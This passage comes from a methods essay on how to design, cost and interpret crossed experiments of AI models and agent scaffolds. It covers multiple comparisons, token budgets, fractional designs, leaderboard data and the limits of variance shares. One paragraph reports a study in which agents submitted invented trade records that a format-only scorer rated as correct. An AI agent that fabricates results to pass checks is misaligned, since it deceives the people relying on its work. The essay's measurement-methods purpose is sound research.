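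Asking each model more questions would hardly narrow the interval, because the six effects differ by far more than sampling error can explain. Testing twelve models with the same spread would reduce the margin from 7.6 points to 4.6. This calculation is optimistic, since researchers choose well-known models rather than drawing them at random. Models from one developer may also respond alike, as runs on one task do. Three of Starace's five models are Claude models, so the five probably count as fewer than five independent examples.

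The same limit applies to scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* examines it with the generalizability coefficient from the previous section, applied to task success. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the coefficient approaches

$$\frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{ms}/n_s}.$$

As before, $\sigma^2_m$ is the variance between models, $\sigma^2_{ms}$ the interaction variance and $n_s$ the number of scaffolds. If the interaction variance is half the variance between models, the ceiling is 0.80 with two scaffolds and 0.89 with four. The formula does not include the number of tasks, so adding tasks cannot raise the ceiling.

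The researchers applied this to nine agent benchmarks with two or three scaffolds each. Existing data ranked fixed configurations very dependably, with coefficients from 0.935 to 0.994. For the models themselves, the coefficients ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised them by at most 0.097. The data may therefore be enough for choosing an agent to deploy but not for making claims about the model inside it. Two or three scaffolds give only an imprecise estimate of the interaction variance, so the exact ceilings on the model coefficients are uncertain.

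Using more varied tasks can help even when adding more tasks of the same kind does not. For rankings across many kinds of agentic work, the researchers project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise the coefficient from about 0.44 to 0.75. Using only coding tasks would similarly limit a study of clarifying questions, because a model that often asks about code may rarely ask about travel bookings.

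### Many comparisons and pre-registration

A crossed experiment involves many comparisons, so some may be significant by chance. Comparing each of three scaffolds with a direct call to the model, for six models on four benchmarks, gives 72 comparisons. If no scaffold had any effect, about 72 × 0.05 = 3.6 of them would be significant at the 5% level.

One remedy is to test all the interactions jointly before looking at particular pairs. Another is to correct the p-values, as Gringras did with Holm's method for his three main comparisons. Holm's method multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three, the next by two and the largest by one, then raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match. The correction raised the p-value from 0.009 to 0.017 for Gringras's ReAct comparison and from 0.010 to 0.017 for the multi-agent comparison.

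Correcting for multiple tests makes real effects harder to detect. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 72 tests, the smallest detectable simple effect in the worked example rises from 5.3 points to 8.0. An experimenter who names a few main comparisons in advance can correct for those alone and label the others exploratory.

Picking out significant results also exaggerates the size of effects. In the worked example, an estimated interaction must reach about 5.3 points to be significant. If the true interaction is 3 points, every significant estimate in the right direction overstates it by at least 75%. If a small study finds a striking interaction, a larger study is therefore likely to find a weaker one.

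Pre-registration limits the choices researchers can make after seeing the results. For a crossed experiment, the plan should fix the models, scaffolds, tasks, number of runs, main comparisons and definition of the behaviour. It should also set when data collection stops, because adding runs until a difference becomes significant produces false findings.

The treatment of failed runs also affects the results. Starace completed 5,907 of his 6,255 planned attempts. On the harder questions, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds was 14 points when he counted attempts that ended in an error as wrong answers, and 28 points when he excluded attempts affected by the fault in Anthropic's service. On the easier questions, the same exclusion reduced the gap from 13 points to 3. He published both versions.

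Gringras repeated his analysis under many combinations of reasonable choices, a method called a *specification curve*. Map-reduce had a significant effect in all 18 primary versions of the analysis. The multi-agent scaffold significantly improved safety in 74.2% of the 384 exploratory versions, although the main analysis had found a small but significant decline. The direction of its effect evidently depends on how a researcher analyses the data.

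Pre-registering an experiment does not correct a poor measure. Zhang and colleagues pre-registered a stress test of agents that collect trade records, and their prediction held under the scorer they had named in advance. That scorer checked only the format of a submission and the agent's own account of its work, and it gave invented records the same score as correct ones. When the researchers compared the same submissions with the true records, the effect disappeared.

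## What does a full crossing cost, and what can a partial one show?

A full crossing pays for every combination of model and scaffold, on every task, as many times as the experimenter repeats it. With $n_T$ tasks and $r$ repeats, the bill is

$$C = \sum_{m,h} n_T \, r \, c_{mh},$$

where $c_{mh}$ is the average price of one run of model $m$ in scaffold $h$. If every run cost the same, the bill would be that price times the number of runs. In practice, prices differ so much between cells that a few cells often account for most of the bill.

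### The price of a run

Providers charge by the token, a word or word fragment, at separate rates for a model's input and output. Most of the tokens an agent uses are input, because the scaffold sends the growing record of the run back to the model with every call. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) measured token use on one small job consisting of six operations on a private code repository, such as creating a branch and opening a pull request. They used seven scaffolds and five models, though not in every combination. A typical completed run used 14,660 input tokens in the scaffold pi and 288,808 in qwen-code, a 20-fold difference. Output differed by a factor of only 1.7.

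Part of the difference comes from text that the scaffold sends regardless of the task. Claude Code includes descriptions of its 27 built-in tools in every request, so its first prompt is about 22,000 tokens long, more than pi typically uses for the whole job.

The same data can be used to estimate the cost of a small crossing. Alier Forment and colleagues used list prices from 3 August 2026. Dividing each model's median cost by its median input gives rough rates per million input tokens, including the cost of output, of $0.105 for GPT-5.6 Luna, $1.15 for GPT-5.6 Terra and $2.06 for Claude Sonnet 5. An experimenter who ran these three models in each of three scaffolds on 100 jobs of this size, repeating each job five times, would have 500 runs per cell.

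**Estimated cost of 500 runs per cell at list prices**

| Model | pi | Codex | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 | $4 | $22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $8 | $47 | $236 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $15 | $85 | $423 |

The total cost is about $840, and the three Claude Code cells account for 81% of it. The most expensive cell costs about 550 times as much as the cheapest.

These estimates assume that a scaffold uses the same number of tokens with every model, which is often wrong. They also rest on very few runs, with only two for Claude Code. When the researchers repeated identical configurations three times, the largest token count was typically 1.5 times the smallest, and in one case 5.4 times. The estimates use medians of completed runs, but a budget depends on the average of all runs, including failed ones, which typically used about twice as many tokens. A pilot with a few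 runs in every cell is a safer basis for a budget.

Providers also charge less for text they have recently processed, which makes up most of an agent's input. A 90% discount on this text cuts the cost of the median run with Sonnet 5 from $0.80 to $0.14.

The small model Qwen3.6-27B used 17,416 tokens in the scaffold Tau and 83,247 in Codex, about five times as many. With an extra server attached, which added 44 tool descriptions to every request, it used 2,418,828 tokens in Codex. The study's most striking figure, a 139-fold gap, compares that run with the Tau run, so it reflects the server as well as the scaffold. Without the server, the widest gap between scaffolds was 18-fold.

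In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev found an even larger gap between scaffolds in a full crossing. They ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 command-line tasks. Tokens per solved task differed by up to 40-fold, while success rates for the same model differed by no more than eight percentage points. Each scaffold also had a typical way of failing that was the same with both models. For example, OpenCode runs tended to idle until they ran out of time. So a scaffold can change how an agent behaves and how many tokens it uses without much change in how often it succeeds.

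### Published bills

Larger tasks cost more. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) cites $350 to $500 for running one agent on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so each run costs $0.70 to $1.00, and the 4,500 runs in the example above would cost $3,150 to $4,500.

The best-documented total cost comes from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 per run. Prices varied widely between models. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

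This was not a full crossing of models and scaffolds, because each benchmark had at most two scaffolds, many of them built for that benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the leaderboard's later total cost at about $46,000 for 242 evaluations, and the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. At that price, running five models in four scaffolds would cost $16,000 with one attempt at each task and $80,000 with five attempts.

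Some of the money goes to runs that can't be used. Kapoor and colleagues discarded a whole scaffold after paying for its runs, because their log analysis showed that it had leaked benchmark data to the agents. In one cell of the experiment by Alier Forment and colleagues, a mistake in a settings file made the server reject every call. The run's cost was still ordinary and the job was partly finished, and the fault appeared only in the agent's closing message. Reading a few complete logs from each cell before starting the main runs takes little effort and can catch such problems.

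### Equal runs, equal tokens or equal money

An experimenter can give every cell the same number of runs and let each run end in its own way. This shows how each configuration behaves as built, and it is the natural choice for finding where a behaviour comes from.

If each run has a token limit, the experiment instead measures how agents behave under the same constraint. With a limit of 20,000 tokens, a typical run in pi could finish the repository job, but Claude Code's first prompt would exceed the limit. Behaviours that come late in a run, such as running the tests before finishing, would become rarer in scaffolds that use more tokens, regardless of the model's tendencies.

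Limiting the money spent on each run shows what a buyer gets for a given price. That result can change when a provider changes its prices, even if the agents stay the same. In Alier Forment and colleagues' data, a typical run with GLM-5.2 cost more than one with GPT-5.6 Terra at list price ($0.124 against $0.105), but less with the discount for repeated text ($0.018 against $0.031).

Dividing the total budget between cells is a different matter, because it changes how many runs each cell gets and leaves the runs themselves alone. Suppose one cell costs $1 per run and another $28, roughly the ratio between pi and Claude Code, and outcomes have the same variance $\sigma^2$ in both. With a budget of $B$ dollars, equal runs means $B/29$ in each cell, and the variance of the difference between the cells is

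$$\frac{\sigma^2}{B/29} + \frac{\sigma^2}{B/29} = \frac{58\,\sigma^2}{B}.$$

Equal money buys $B/2$ cheap runs and $B/56$ expensive ones, and the variance is again $58\sigma^2/B$. The best division lies between the two. It makes the number of runs in each cell proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt{c}$, where $c$ is the price per run. Here that means about 5.3 cheap runs for every expensive one, and the variance falls to

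$$\frac{(1+\sqrt{28})^2\,\sigma^2}{B} \approx \frac{39.6\,\sigma^2}{B},$$

which is 32% lower for the same money.

When cells have different numbers of runs, the experimenter should still use every task in every cell, so that configurations are compared on the same tasks, and put the extra runs into repeats. To find a scaffold's main effect, they should average the cell averages, because pooling all the runs would give more weight to the cheap models, which have more runs.

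### Running half the grid

The other way to save money is to leave out some cells, but what the experiment can show depends heavily on which ones. Half of a two-by-two grid is of little use. Running only model A in scaffold X and model B in scaffold Y gives the comparison of two finished agents from the first section, where a single difference is the only estimate of both the model's effect and the scaffold's. Statisticians call two effects *aliases* when the chosen cells give the same estimate for both.

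Aliasing is harder to notice with three factors. Suppose an experimenter wants to study the model, a memory component and a planning component, and runs four of the eight combinations. Suppose also that the two models behave identically, asking a clarifying question in 60% of runs when memory and planning are both on or both off, and in 40% when only one is on.

**Invented figures: four of the eight combinations**

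| Model | Memory | Planning | Runs with a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | On | Off | 40% |
| A | Off | On | 40% |
| B | On | On | 60% |
| B | Off | Off | 60% |

Model B appears to ask 20 points more often than model A, although the models are the same. The whole difference comes from the interaction between memory and planning, which is aliased with the model's main effect. These four cells can't separate the two effects, even though each model has run once with each component on and once with it off.

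Five factors with two levels each leave more room. Call them A to E, and write each level as −1 or +1. Of the 32 cells, the experimenter runs the 16 in which the product of all five levels is +1:

$$ABCDE = +1.$$

Any level multiplied by itself is 1. Multiplying both sides by $A$ therefore gives $A = BCDE$, so the main effect of A is an alias of the interaction among the other four factors. Multiplying by $AB$ gives $AB = CDE$, so the interaction between A and B is an alias of the three-way interaction among C, D and E. The same pattern holds for every other main effect and pair.

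Sixteen cells yield 16 estimates: the overall average, five main effects and ten two-way interactions. If all three-way and higher interactions are negligible, each estimate measures only the effect it is named for. If one factor were the model and the other four were scaffold components, four of the ten interactions would show whether each component affects the two models differently.

Spreading 1,600 runs over all 32 cells, 50 in each, estimates the same effects as precisely as a half grid with 100 runs in each of 16 cells, and it avoids the aliasing. Leaving cells out is useful when each cell needs setup work, however many runs it gets, such as getting a scaffold to run with an unfamiliar model. Kapoor and colleagues found that many agents had support for specific models hard-coded and needed changes to work with others.

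The assumption that three-way interactions are negligible can fail. Liu's experiment ran all 32 combinations of five components, so we can use its scores to check what running only half of them would have missed. In the full data, the three-way interaction among tool use, structured reasoning and reflection averages 0.098 over the four settings of planning and memory. Running only the combinations where the product is +1 would add half of that, 0.049, to the estimated interaction between planning and memory. That is more than the largest two-way interaction in the full data, 0.031. The three-way estimate is noisy, but these data don't justify treating the interaction as negligible.

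Three-way interactions are most plausible when components do related work or depend on each other. For example, a self-review step may matter only if the agent has a plan to review and a memory that retains it. An experimenter who suspects such an interaction should test every combination of those factors and leave out cells elsewhere in the design.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a half grid in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*. They added four components to a coding agent that writes input files for scientific simulators, and measured the files' quality. The components were a documentation search, a memory of common terms, a file checker the agent can call, and a final check that stops it from finishing with invalid files. They ran eight of the 16 combinations, plus three more.

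With only four factors, the eight cells leave the two-way interactions aliased in pairs. For example, the interaction between search and memory is aliased with the one between the checker and the final check. The checker and the final check apply the same test to the files, so having one probably makes the other less useful. In the eight cells alone, that overlap could be mistaken for an interaction between search and memory. If higher-order interactions are negligible, three well-chosen extra cells are enough, in principle, to separate the interactions in all three pairs.

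### Partial grids of models and scaffolds

Experiments that cross whole models with whole scaffolds usually include more than two of each. Five models and five scaffolds make 25 cells. If the model and scaffold effects simply add, nine numbers describe the whole grid: a baseline, four differences between models and four between scaffolds. Nine cells can be enough to estimate them, as long as the cells connect every model and scaffold. For example, running model A in scaffold X, model B in X and model B in scaffold Y connects A to Y without running A in Y.

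The other 16 cells provide the information about interactions. With only nine cells, the additive description fits the data perfectly even when it is wrong, and each further cell adds one check on it. For example, in the first section's invented table, the additive prediction for A in Y from the other three cells is 20 points too high. A partial grid should therefore include some complete two-by-two blocks, preferably with models from different developers.

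### Screening before crossing

A staged design uses a small share of its runs to test many factors, then uses the rest to study a few of them. Suppose there are five two-level factors and 100 tasks. A full grid with five repeats takes 16,000 runs. A half grid with one run per task takes 1,600. If three factors then seem worth studying, crossing them in full with five repeats takes another 4,000. The total is 5,600 runs, about a third of what the full grid takes.

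The screen should not drop a factor just because its main effect is small. In the safety experiment described earlier, the map-reduce scaffold barely changed sycophancy on average but created a large difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4. A screen based only on averages would have dropped the most interesting factor. Screening only on a cheap model is just as risky. In Liu's single-seed results, adding reflection to tool use lowered the score by 0.072 with Llama 3.1 8B and raised it by 0.072 with the 70B version.

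Screening also exaggerates the effects it finds because it selects striking results. Liu's study ran all 32 combinations with one seed, then 16 of them with ten seeds. Tool use alone beat all five components together by 0.074 in the first stage and by 0.056 over the ten seeds, which include the original one. Without the original seed, the p-value for the difference rises from 0.023 to 0.046. The final estimate should come only from fresh runs.

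### Runs that nobody planned as an experiment

Public leaderboards hold thousands of agent runs that somebody else has paid for. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 64,380 such runs on SWE-bench Verified, from 126 configurations in 43 scaffolds. Researchers often derive rules from agents' logs, such as "successful agents test after they edit", but usually from only one scaffold. Ma and colleagues asked whether such rules hold in other scaffolds.

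They wrote 45 programs to read the different log formats and sorted every action into one of six categories, such as exploring, modifying or testing. Agreement was high on 500 hand-labelled steps, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.85.

No one had crossed the models with the scaffolds, so Ma and colleagues looked for parts of the data where either the model or the scaffold stays fixed. One part has 16,522 runs of 33 models in a single scaffold, mini-swe-agent. Another has three models that each appear in six to eight scaffolds. For these three, they ranked the values of nine features and measured how much of the variation in the ranks was between scaffolds.

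**Three models that each appear in several scaffolds**

| Model | Scaffolds | Runs | Median share of variation between scaffolds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 | 3,985 | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 | 5,414 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 3,459 | 56% |

The differences persisted when the researchers compared runs of the same model on the same task, so the scaffolds evidently change what these models do. As in other comparisons of whole scaffolds, the data cannot show which difference between the scaffolds is responsible. The part with a single scaffold does not hold that scaffold fully constant, because mini-swe-agent went through many versions while new models came out. Ma and colleagues used nine models that all ran in version 1.0.0 as a stricter baseline.

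In their main analysis, they compare successful and failed runs separately within each configuration on some feature, such as the *error rate*, the share of steps that return an error. The measure $r$ is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a lower value than a randomly chosen failed run, minus the probability that it has a higher one. A positive $r$ means that successful runs tend to have lower values. They computed $r$ for the 119 configurations that had enough runs of both kinds.

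Lower error rates were associated with success in 47 configurations, with failure in 48, and with neither in the other 24. A rule about errors drawn from one scaffold would therefore be wrong about as often as right if applied to all of them.

Even if the error rate had nothing to do with success in any configuration, chance alone would make about half of the values of $r$ positive and half negative. Ma and colleagues are therefore too quick to treat the even split as direct evidence that the same signal has opposite meanings. Better evidence is that about 69% of the variation in $r$ exceeds what sampling noise would produce. The average is almost exactly zero (0.006), so true values that differ from each other must lie on both sides of it.

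The researchers suggest that errors mean different things in different workflows. An agent that explores for a long time may run into errors because it is lost, while one that edits and tests in short cycles may see many errors on the way to a fix. The definition of an error may also contribute, because it includes failing tests, so an agent that takes care to reproduce a bug with a failing test first has a higher error rate.

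Task difficulty is another possible explanation. Configurations solve different tasks, so the mix of easy and hard tasks among their successes differs. A planned experiment could remove this problem by running each configuration several times on each task, then comparing its successful and failed runs on the same task.

Some rules held in nearly every configuration. Shorter runs were associated with success in 111 configurations and with failure in 4. Going back and forth between the same actions was associated with failure in 102 and with success in 8. Testing after an edit is often recommended, but it was associated with success in 50 configurations and with failure in 33.

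### What the 64% and 10% describe

The relationship between a run's length and its success, $r$, is stronger in some configurations than in others. Ma and colleagues report that, when length is measured in turns, 64% of the variation in $r$ between configurations is associated with the scaffold's name and 10% with the model's family. These percentages do not describe variation in how long agents take.

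For example, suppose runs average 40 turns in both scaffold X and scaffold Y. In X, successful runs are much shorter than failed ones, and $r$ is 0.5 with every model. In Y, they are only slightly shorter, and $r$ is 0.1 with every model. The scaffold then explains 100% of the variation in $r$ and none of the variation in average run length.

The calculation starts with $\tau^2_{\text{null}}$, the variance of $r$ between configurations after removing sampling noise. It then gives each scaffold its own average and measures the variance that remains:

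$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\tau^2_{\text{residual}}}{\tau^2_{\text{null}}}.$$

A separate calculation does the same for six model families. Each calculation leaves out the other factor, so the two percentages can overlap and, for some features, could add up to more than 100%.

With 43 scaffold names for at most 119 configurations, even meaningless names would seem to explain a lot. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the names at random, the scaffold explained 33% on average, and over 45% in one shuffle out of 20. The 64% for turns is well above that level, but the 35.5% for the error rate is not. The data therefore do not show that scaffolds are the reason errors mean different things in different configurations. For four other signals, including testing after an edit, the model family explained more than chance would, and the scaffold did not.

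### Which pairings are missing

The gaps in leaderboard data are a more serious problem than the noise. Ma and colleagues' data include only 74 (9.3%) of the 792 possible combinations of scaffold and model family. By their count for this table, 36 of the 44 scaffolds appear with only one model family.

If scaffold Y has run only with model B, every run in Y reflects the effects of the scaffold, the model and their interaction. If B has also run in other scaffolds, an analyst can subtract B's usual behaviour, but the remainder still combines the effect of Y with the interaction between B and Y. If B has run nowhere else, even that subtraction is impossible. For most scaffolds, the name also identifies a model family, so the scaffold's 64% may include some effects of models.

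The missing pairings are also not random, because developers submit their best configurations. Suppose scaffold Y makes weak models repeat themselves endlessly. Its developers will notice and submit Y only with a strong model. In the public data, agents using Y will then hardly ever repeat themselves, and the scaffold will look harmless. More such submissions would not correct this, because developers would still leave out the pairings that reveal the problem.

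Leaderboard data are therefore good for finding candidates, such as a signal whose meaning seems to change between scaffolds. Testing a candidate takes new runs, though the four cells of a two-by-two block may be enough. Ma and colleagues tried a small intervention in SWE-agent that made the agent search again for the right place in the code after an error. The agent solved three of 14 tasks with the change and two without it, but 14 tasks are far too few to show whether the change helped.

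### Predicting a pairing that nobody has run

Ge and colleagues fill the gaps with a statistical model instead of new runs. They start from *item response theory*, which testing agencies use to compare students who have answered different exam questions. It gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and the gap between them sets the probability of a correct answer. Ge and colleagues split an agent's ability into a part for its model, $\theta_m$, and a part for its scaffold, $\theta_s$. With $\beta_j$ as the difficulty of task $j$, the probability of success is

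$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m + \theta_s - \beta_j)}}.$$

This equation has no interaction term, so a better scaffold multiplies every model's odds of success by the same factor. One can therefore add the model's part and the scaffold's part for any pair in which each appears in the data, even if they never appear together.

To test it, Ge and colleagues hid some pairings and predicted their results from the rest. They scored the predictions by the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5.

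**Accuracy of predictions for hidden pairings**

| Prediction based on | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The task's average success rate only | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Task, model and scaffold | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| The same type of model, fitted with the hidden results included | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The predictions come close to the best this type of predictive model can do, but they are weak evidence that models and scaffolds do not interact. Task difficulty alone gives a score of about 0.85. Ge and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the model and scaffold parts, in a test that hid individual results. Adding them scored 0.939, and using only the larger scored 0.937. The second rule implies a strong interaction, since improving the weaker part would not help until it overtook the stronger one. A test that barely separates these two rules is unlikely to detect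 a moderate interaction.

The hidden pairings also came from leaderboards, so somebody had considered each one worth submitting. Ge and colleagues warn that additivity may no longer hold as developers train more models together with particular scaffolds.

The method can save runs. For 30 hidden pairings on SWE-bench Verified, its advance predictions of ability were off by 0.79 on average, about as accurate as estimates from ten randomly chosen tasks. That is a large error for a single configuration. On a task with a predicted success rate of 50%, an error that large would mean a true rate of about 31% or 69%. The method then chooses the most informative tasks to run next, those where success and failure seem about equally likely. By about 40 tasks, starting from the prediction no longer made a difference.

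All of these results concern task success, but the same equation could describe a behavioural tendency, such as asking clarifying questions. The outcome would be whether the agent asks one, and task difficulty would become how little the task invites one. The prediction for an untested pairing would then serve as a baseline. If new runs of that pairing differed from it by more than the prediction error, that would suggest an interaction between the model and the scaffold.

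## Can a percentage of a behaviour be credited to the model?

Many crossed experiments report variance shares, the fractions of the variation in their data that a statistical model assigns to each factor. A share of 60% for the AI model describes the differences within a particular set of configurations, and doesn't mean that the AI model produces 60% of the behaviour. The share can change when someone adds a scaffold to the set, even if every existing configuration behaves as before.

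This is one reason published figures disagree so widely. Ríos-García and colleagues credit 41.4% of explained variance to the models' reasoning ability and 1.5% to the scaffold. In an experiment on clarifying questions, the scaffold's share is almost four times the model's.

### Splitting the variation into four parts

*MedicalHarness* uses the standard calculation for an experiment in which every model runs in every scaffold equally often. It starts from the equation given earlier, which adds to the overall mean $\mu$ a term each for the model ($\alpha_m$), the scaffold ($\beta_h$), their interaction ($\gamma_{mh}$) and the variation between repeats ($\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$). Squaring each of these terms and adding up the squares over all results gives

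$$\underbrace{\sum (y_{mh\sigma}-\mu)^2}_{SS_T} = \underbrace{\sum \alpha_m^2}_{SS_M} + \underbrace{\sum \beta_h^2}_{SS_H} + \underbrace{\sum \gamma_{mh}^2}_{SS_{MH}} + \underbrace{\sum \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}^2}_{SS_E}.$$

The products of different terms cancel out because the design is balanced. Dividing each sum on the right by $SS_T$ gives the shares for the model, the scaffold, the interaction and the variation between repeats.

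The rates in the first section's invented table of clarifying questions have an overall mean of 40%. If we treat them as exact, there is no variation between repeats.

**The invented table, split into effects (percentage points)**

| Configuration | Rate | Model effect | Scaffold effect | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A in X | 20 | −15 | −10 | +5 |
| A in Y | 30 | −15 | +10 | −5 |
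| B in X | 40 | +15 | −10 | −5 |
| B in Y | 70 | +15 | +10 | +5 |
| Sum of squares | 1,400 (around the mean) | 900 | 400 | 100 |

The model's share is 900/1,400 = 64%, the scaffold's is 29% and the interaction's is 7%. Squaring the effects exaggerates the gap between the model and the scaffold. The model's main effect is 1.5 times the scaffold's (30 points against 20), but its share is 2.25 times as large.

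The shares also depend on whether the analyst works with averages or single runs. In a single run, the agent either asks a question or doesn't. With an overall rate of 40%, the variance of single outcomes is 40 × 60 = 2,400 squared points, and only 350 of these come from differences between configurations. The same table then gives 9% for the model, 4% for the scaffold, 1% for the interaction and 85% for variation within configurations. This partly explains why the scaffold accounted for only 0.5% of the variation in Gringras's single answers.

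### Adding a scaffold that forbids questions

Suppose the experimenter adds a scaffold Z whose prompt forbids questions, and both models obey it. The rates in X and Y stay the same, and both rates in Z are 0%.

**Shares of the variation in the invented rates (%)**

| Scaffolds in the experiment | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X and Y | 64 | 29 | 7 |
| X, Y and Z | 17 | 72 | 11 |

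Adding Z changes both sums of squares, even though the models are the same. The scaffold's rises from 400 to 2,533 because Z is so different from the other two scaffolds. The model's falls from 900 to 600 because the average gap between the models shrinks from 30 points to 20, which outweighs the increase from four cells to six.

The 64% is therefore not a property of model A or model B, and it doesn't mean that the model caused 64% of the questions that B asks in Y. A developer who read it that way might retrain B to reduce the questions, when one line in the prompt would remove all of them. A small share for the scaffold shows only that the scaffolds in the experiment differed little in their average effect. Another scaffold could still have a large effect.

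### Lewontin's argument

Geneticists had this dispute long before AI agents existed. They divided the variation in traits such as height into shares for genes and environment, and some readers took these shares to show how far a better environment could change a trait. Lewontin (1974), in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes*, argued that the shares cannot show this when genes and environment interact.

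Richard Lewontin began with cases where dividing the credit makes no sense. If two men build a wall and both lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, no count shows how much of the wall is due to each. An agent's actions are like the second wall, because each one needs both a prompt from the scaffold and a reply from the model.

Analysis of variance divides up the differences between cases instead of a single case, which seems to avoid this problem, but Lewontin replied that the result holds only for the genotypes and environments in the data and how common each of them is. To know what a change would do, a geneticist needs the *norm of reaction*, which is the trait that a given genotype develops in each environment. For agents, this is a row of the table, which gives the rates at which one model asks questions in X, Y and Z. Many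 different tables can give the same shares, so nobody can work out the rows from the shares.

The extreme case is a complete crossover. If model A asks in 30% of runs in scaffold X and 50% in scaffold Y, and model B does the reverse, both main effects are zero and the interaction accounts for all the variation. The model's share is then 0%, even though replacing the model changes the rate by 20 points in either scaffold.

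The argument is strongest when the model and scaffold interact. Without an interaction, replacing model A with model B would have the same effect in each scaffold, but the percentages would still depend on which scaffolds the experimenter had included.

### What survives the argument

One reply is that a share is valid for a stated population. A company that runs models A and B in scaffolds X and Y may want to know how much the model and the scaffold each contribute to the differences among its own agents. It should then weight each configuration by how often it is used. If 90% of the company's runs use scaffold X, and both models are equally common in each scaffold, the shares in the invented table become 73% for the model, 22% for the scaffold and 5% for the interaction. But researchers rarely have such a population in mind. They choose scaffolds that are well known or easy to install,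 then report the share as if it applied to scaffolds in general.

Another reply is that Lewontin's objection applies to the percentages but not to the experiment. If moving model B from scaffold X to scaffold Y raises the rate of the behaviour by 30 points, and everything else stays the same, the change of scaffold caused the rise. Simple effects like this one are causal however large the interaction between model and scaffold is.

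*MedicalHarness* built a scaffold for medical tasks, then removed its planning component, which shows the model its current plan at every turn. On web browser tasks, GPT-OSS-120B's median run fell from 176.5 turns to 63, and its success rate fell by 18 points. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate on these tasks did not change, but on clinical calculations, the number of its runs that ended without the required output rose from 24 to 47 out of 96. The planning component evidently helps both models finish, but on different tasks, and a single percentage for "planning" would hide that difference.

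A third reply accepts that the interaction belongs to both factors and divides it by an explicit rule. The usual choice is the *Shapley value*, which Shapley (1953) introduced in *A Value for n-Person Games* to divide the proceeds of cooperation among players. With $n$ factors, one goes through all $n!$ orders in which the factors could change and averages what each factor adds:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\big].$$

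$P_i$ is the set of factors that have changed before factor $i$ in a given order, and $v$ is the rate once those factors have changed. For the 50-point gap between A in X and B in Y, the two orders are the two routes described in the first section. Averaging each factor's contribution over both orders gives 30 points to the model and 20 to the scaffold. The contributions add up to the whole gap in any order, so their averages do too.

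A stated rule removes the arbitrary choice of order, but the percentage still depends on which quantity is divided and which two configurations are compared. Dividing the 50-point gap credits 60% to the model. Dividing the variance by the same rule, with half of the interaction's 7% going to each factor, credits 68%. If the comparison is instead between model A in scaffold X and model B in scaffold Z, the rate falls from 20% to 0%. The model's value is then +10 points and the scaffold's is −30, or −50% and 150% of the change.

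A Shapley value can also hide how a component's effect depends on the other components, because it averages over their combinations. In Liu's single-seed scores for tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, reflection has a Shapley value of −0.0005, out of a total gain of 0.224. Yet reflection lowered the score when added to tool use alone, and raised it by 0.054 when structured reasoning was already present. A developer who saw only the value near zero could wrongly conclude that reflection did nothing.

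### One scaffold can reverse the order

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents ask for clarification when their instructions are unclear. They tested five models in four scaffolds on 48 tasks. Each task had a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran every version three times with each model-scaffold pair, for a total of 20,160 runs. GPT-5.5 identified the requests for clarification, and the researchers audited its labels. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the experiment doesn't measure how well agents use the answers.

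**Runs with a request for clarification, averaged over the six unclear versions (%)**

| Model | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.6 | 9.5 | 33.0 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.9 | 13.4 | 47.3 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1 | 9.6 | 10.5 | 19.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 32.1 | 5.9 |

Asking seems to depend more on the scaffold than on the model only when NullClaw, one of the four scaffolds, is included. With all four, the standard deviation is 7.4 points for the scaffolds' averages and 3.9 for the models' averages. Without NullClaw, it is 0.9 points for scaffolds and 2.7 for models. Huang and colleagues found that the contrast between NullClaw and the other three scaffolds accounts for 98.9% of the variance between scaffold averages.

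Applying the sum-of-squares calculation to the 20 rates gives 12.5% for the model, 46.4% for the scaffold and 41.1% for the interaction. Leaving out the NullClaw scaffold changes the shares to 44.6%, 4.9% and 50.5%. NullClaw is a real product, but it makes the same kind of difference as the invented scaffold Z.

Both sets of shares are correct, but anyone who uses NullClaw needs the set that includes it, and that set would mislead anyone choosing between the other three scaffolds. The table is more informative than either set because it shows that NullClaw makes the two DeepSeek models and GLM-5.3 ask far more often but has much less effect on the two GPT models. It also shows that GPT-5.6 Sol asks most often in OpenClaw, where the other models seldom ask. Each rate comes from 864 runs, so chance can explain only a small part of this interaction between model and scaffold.

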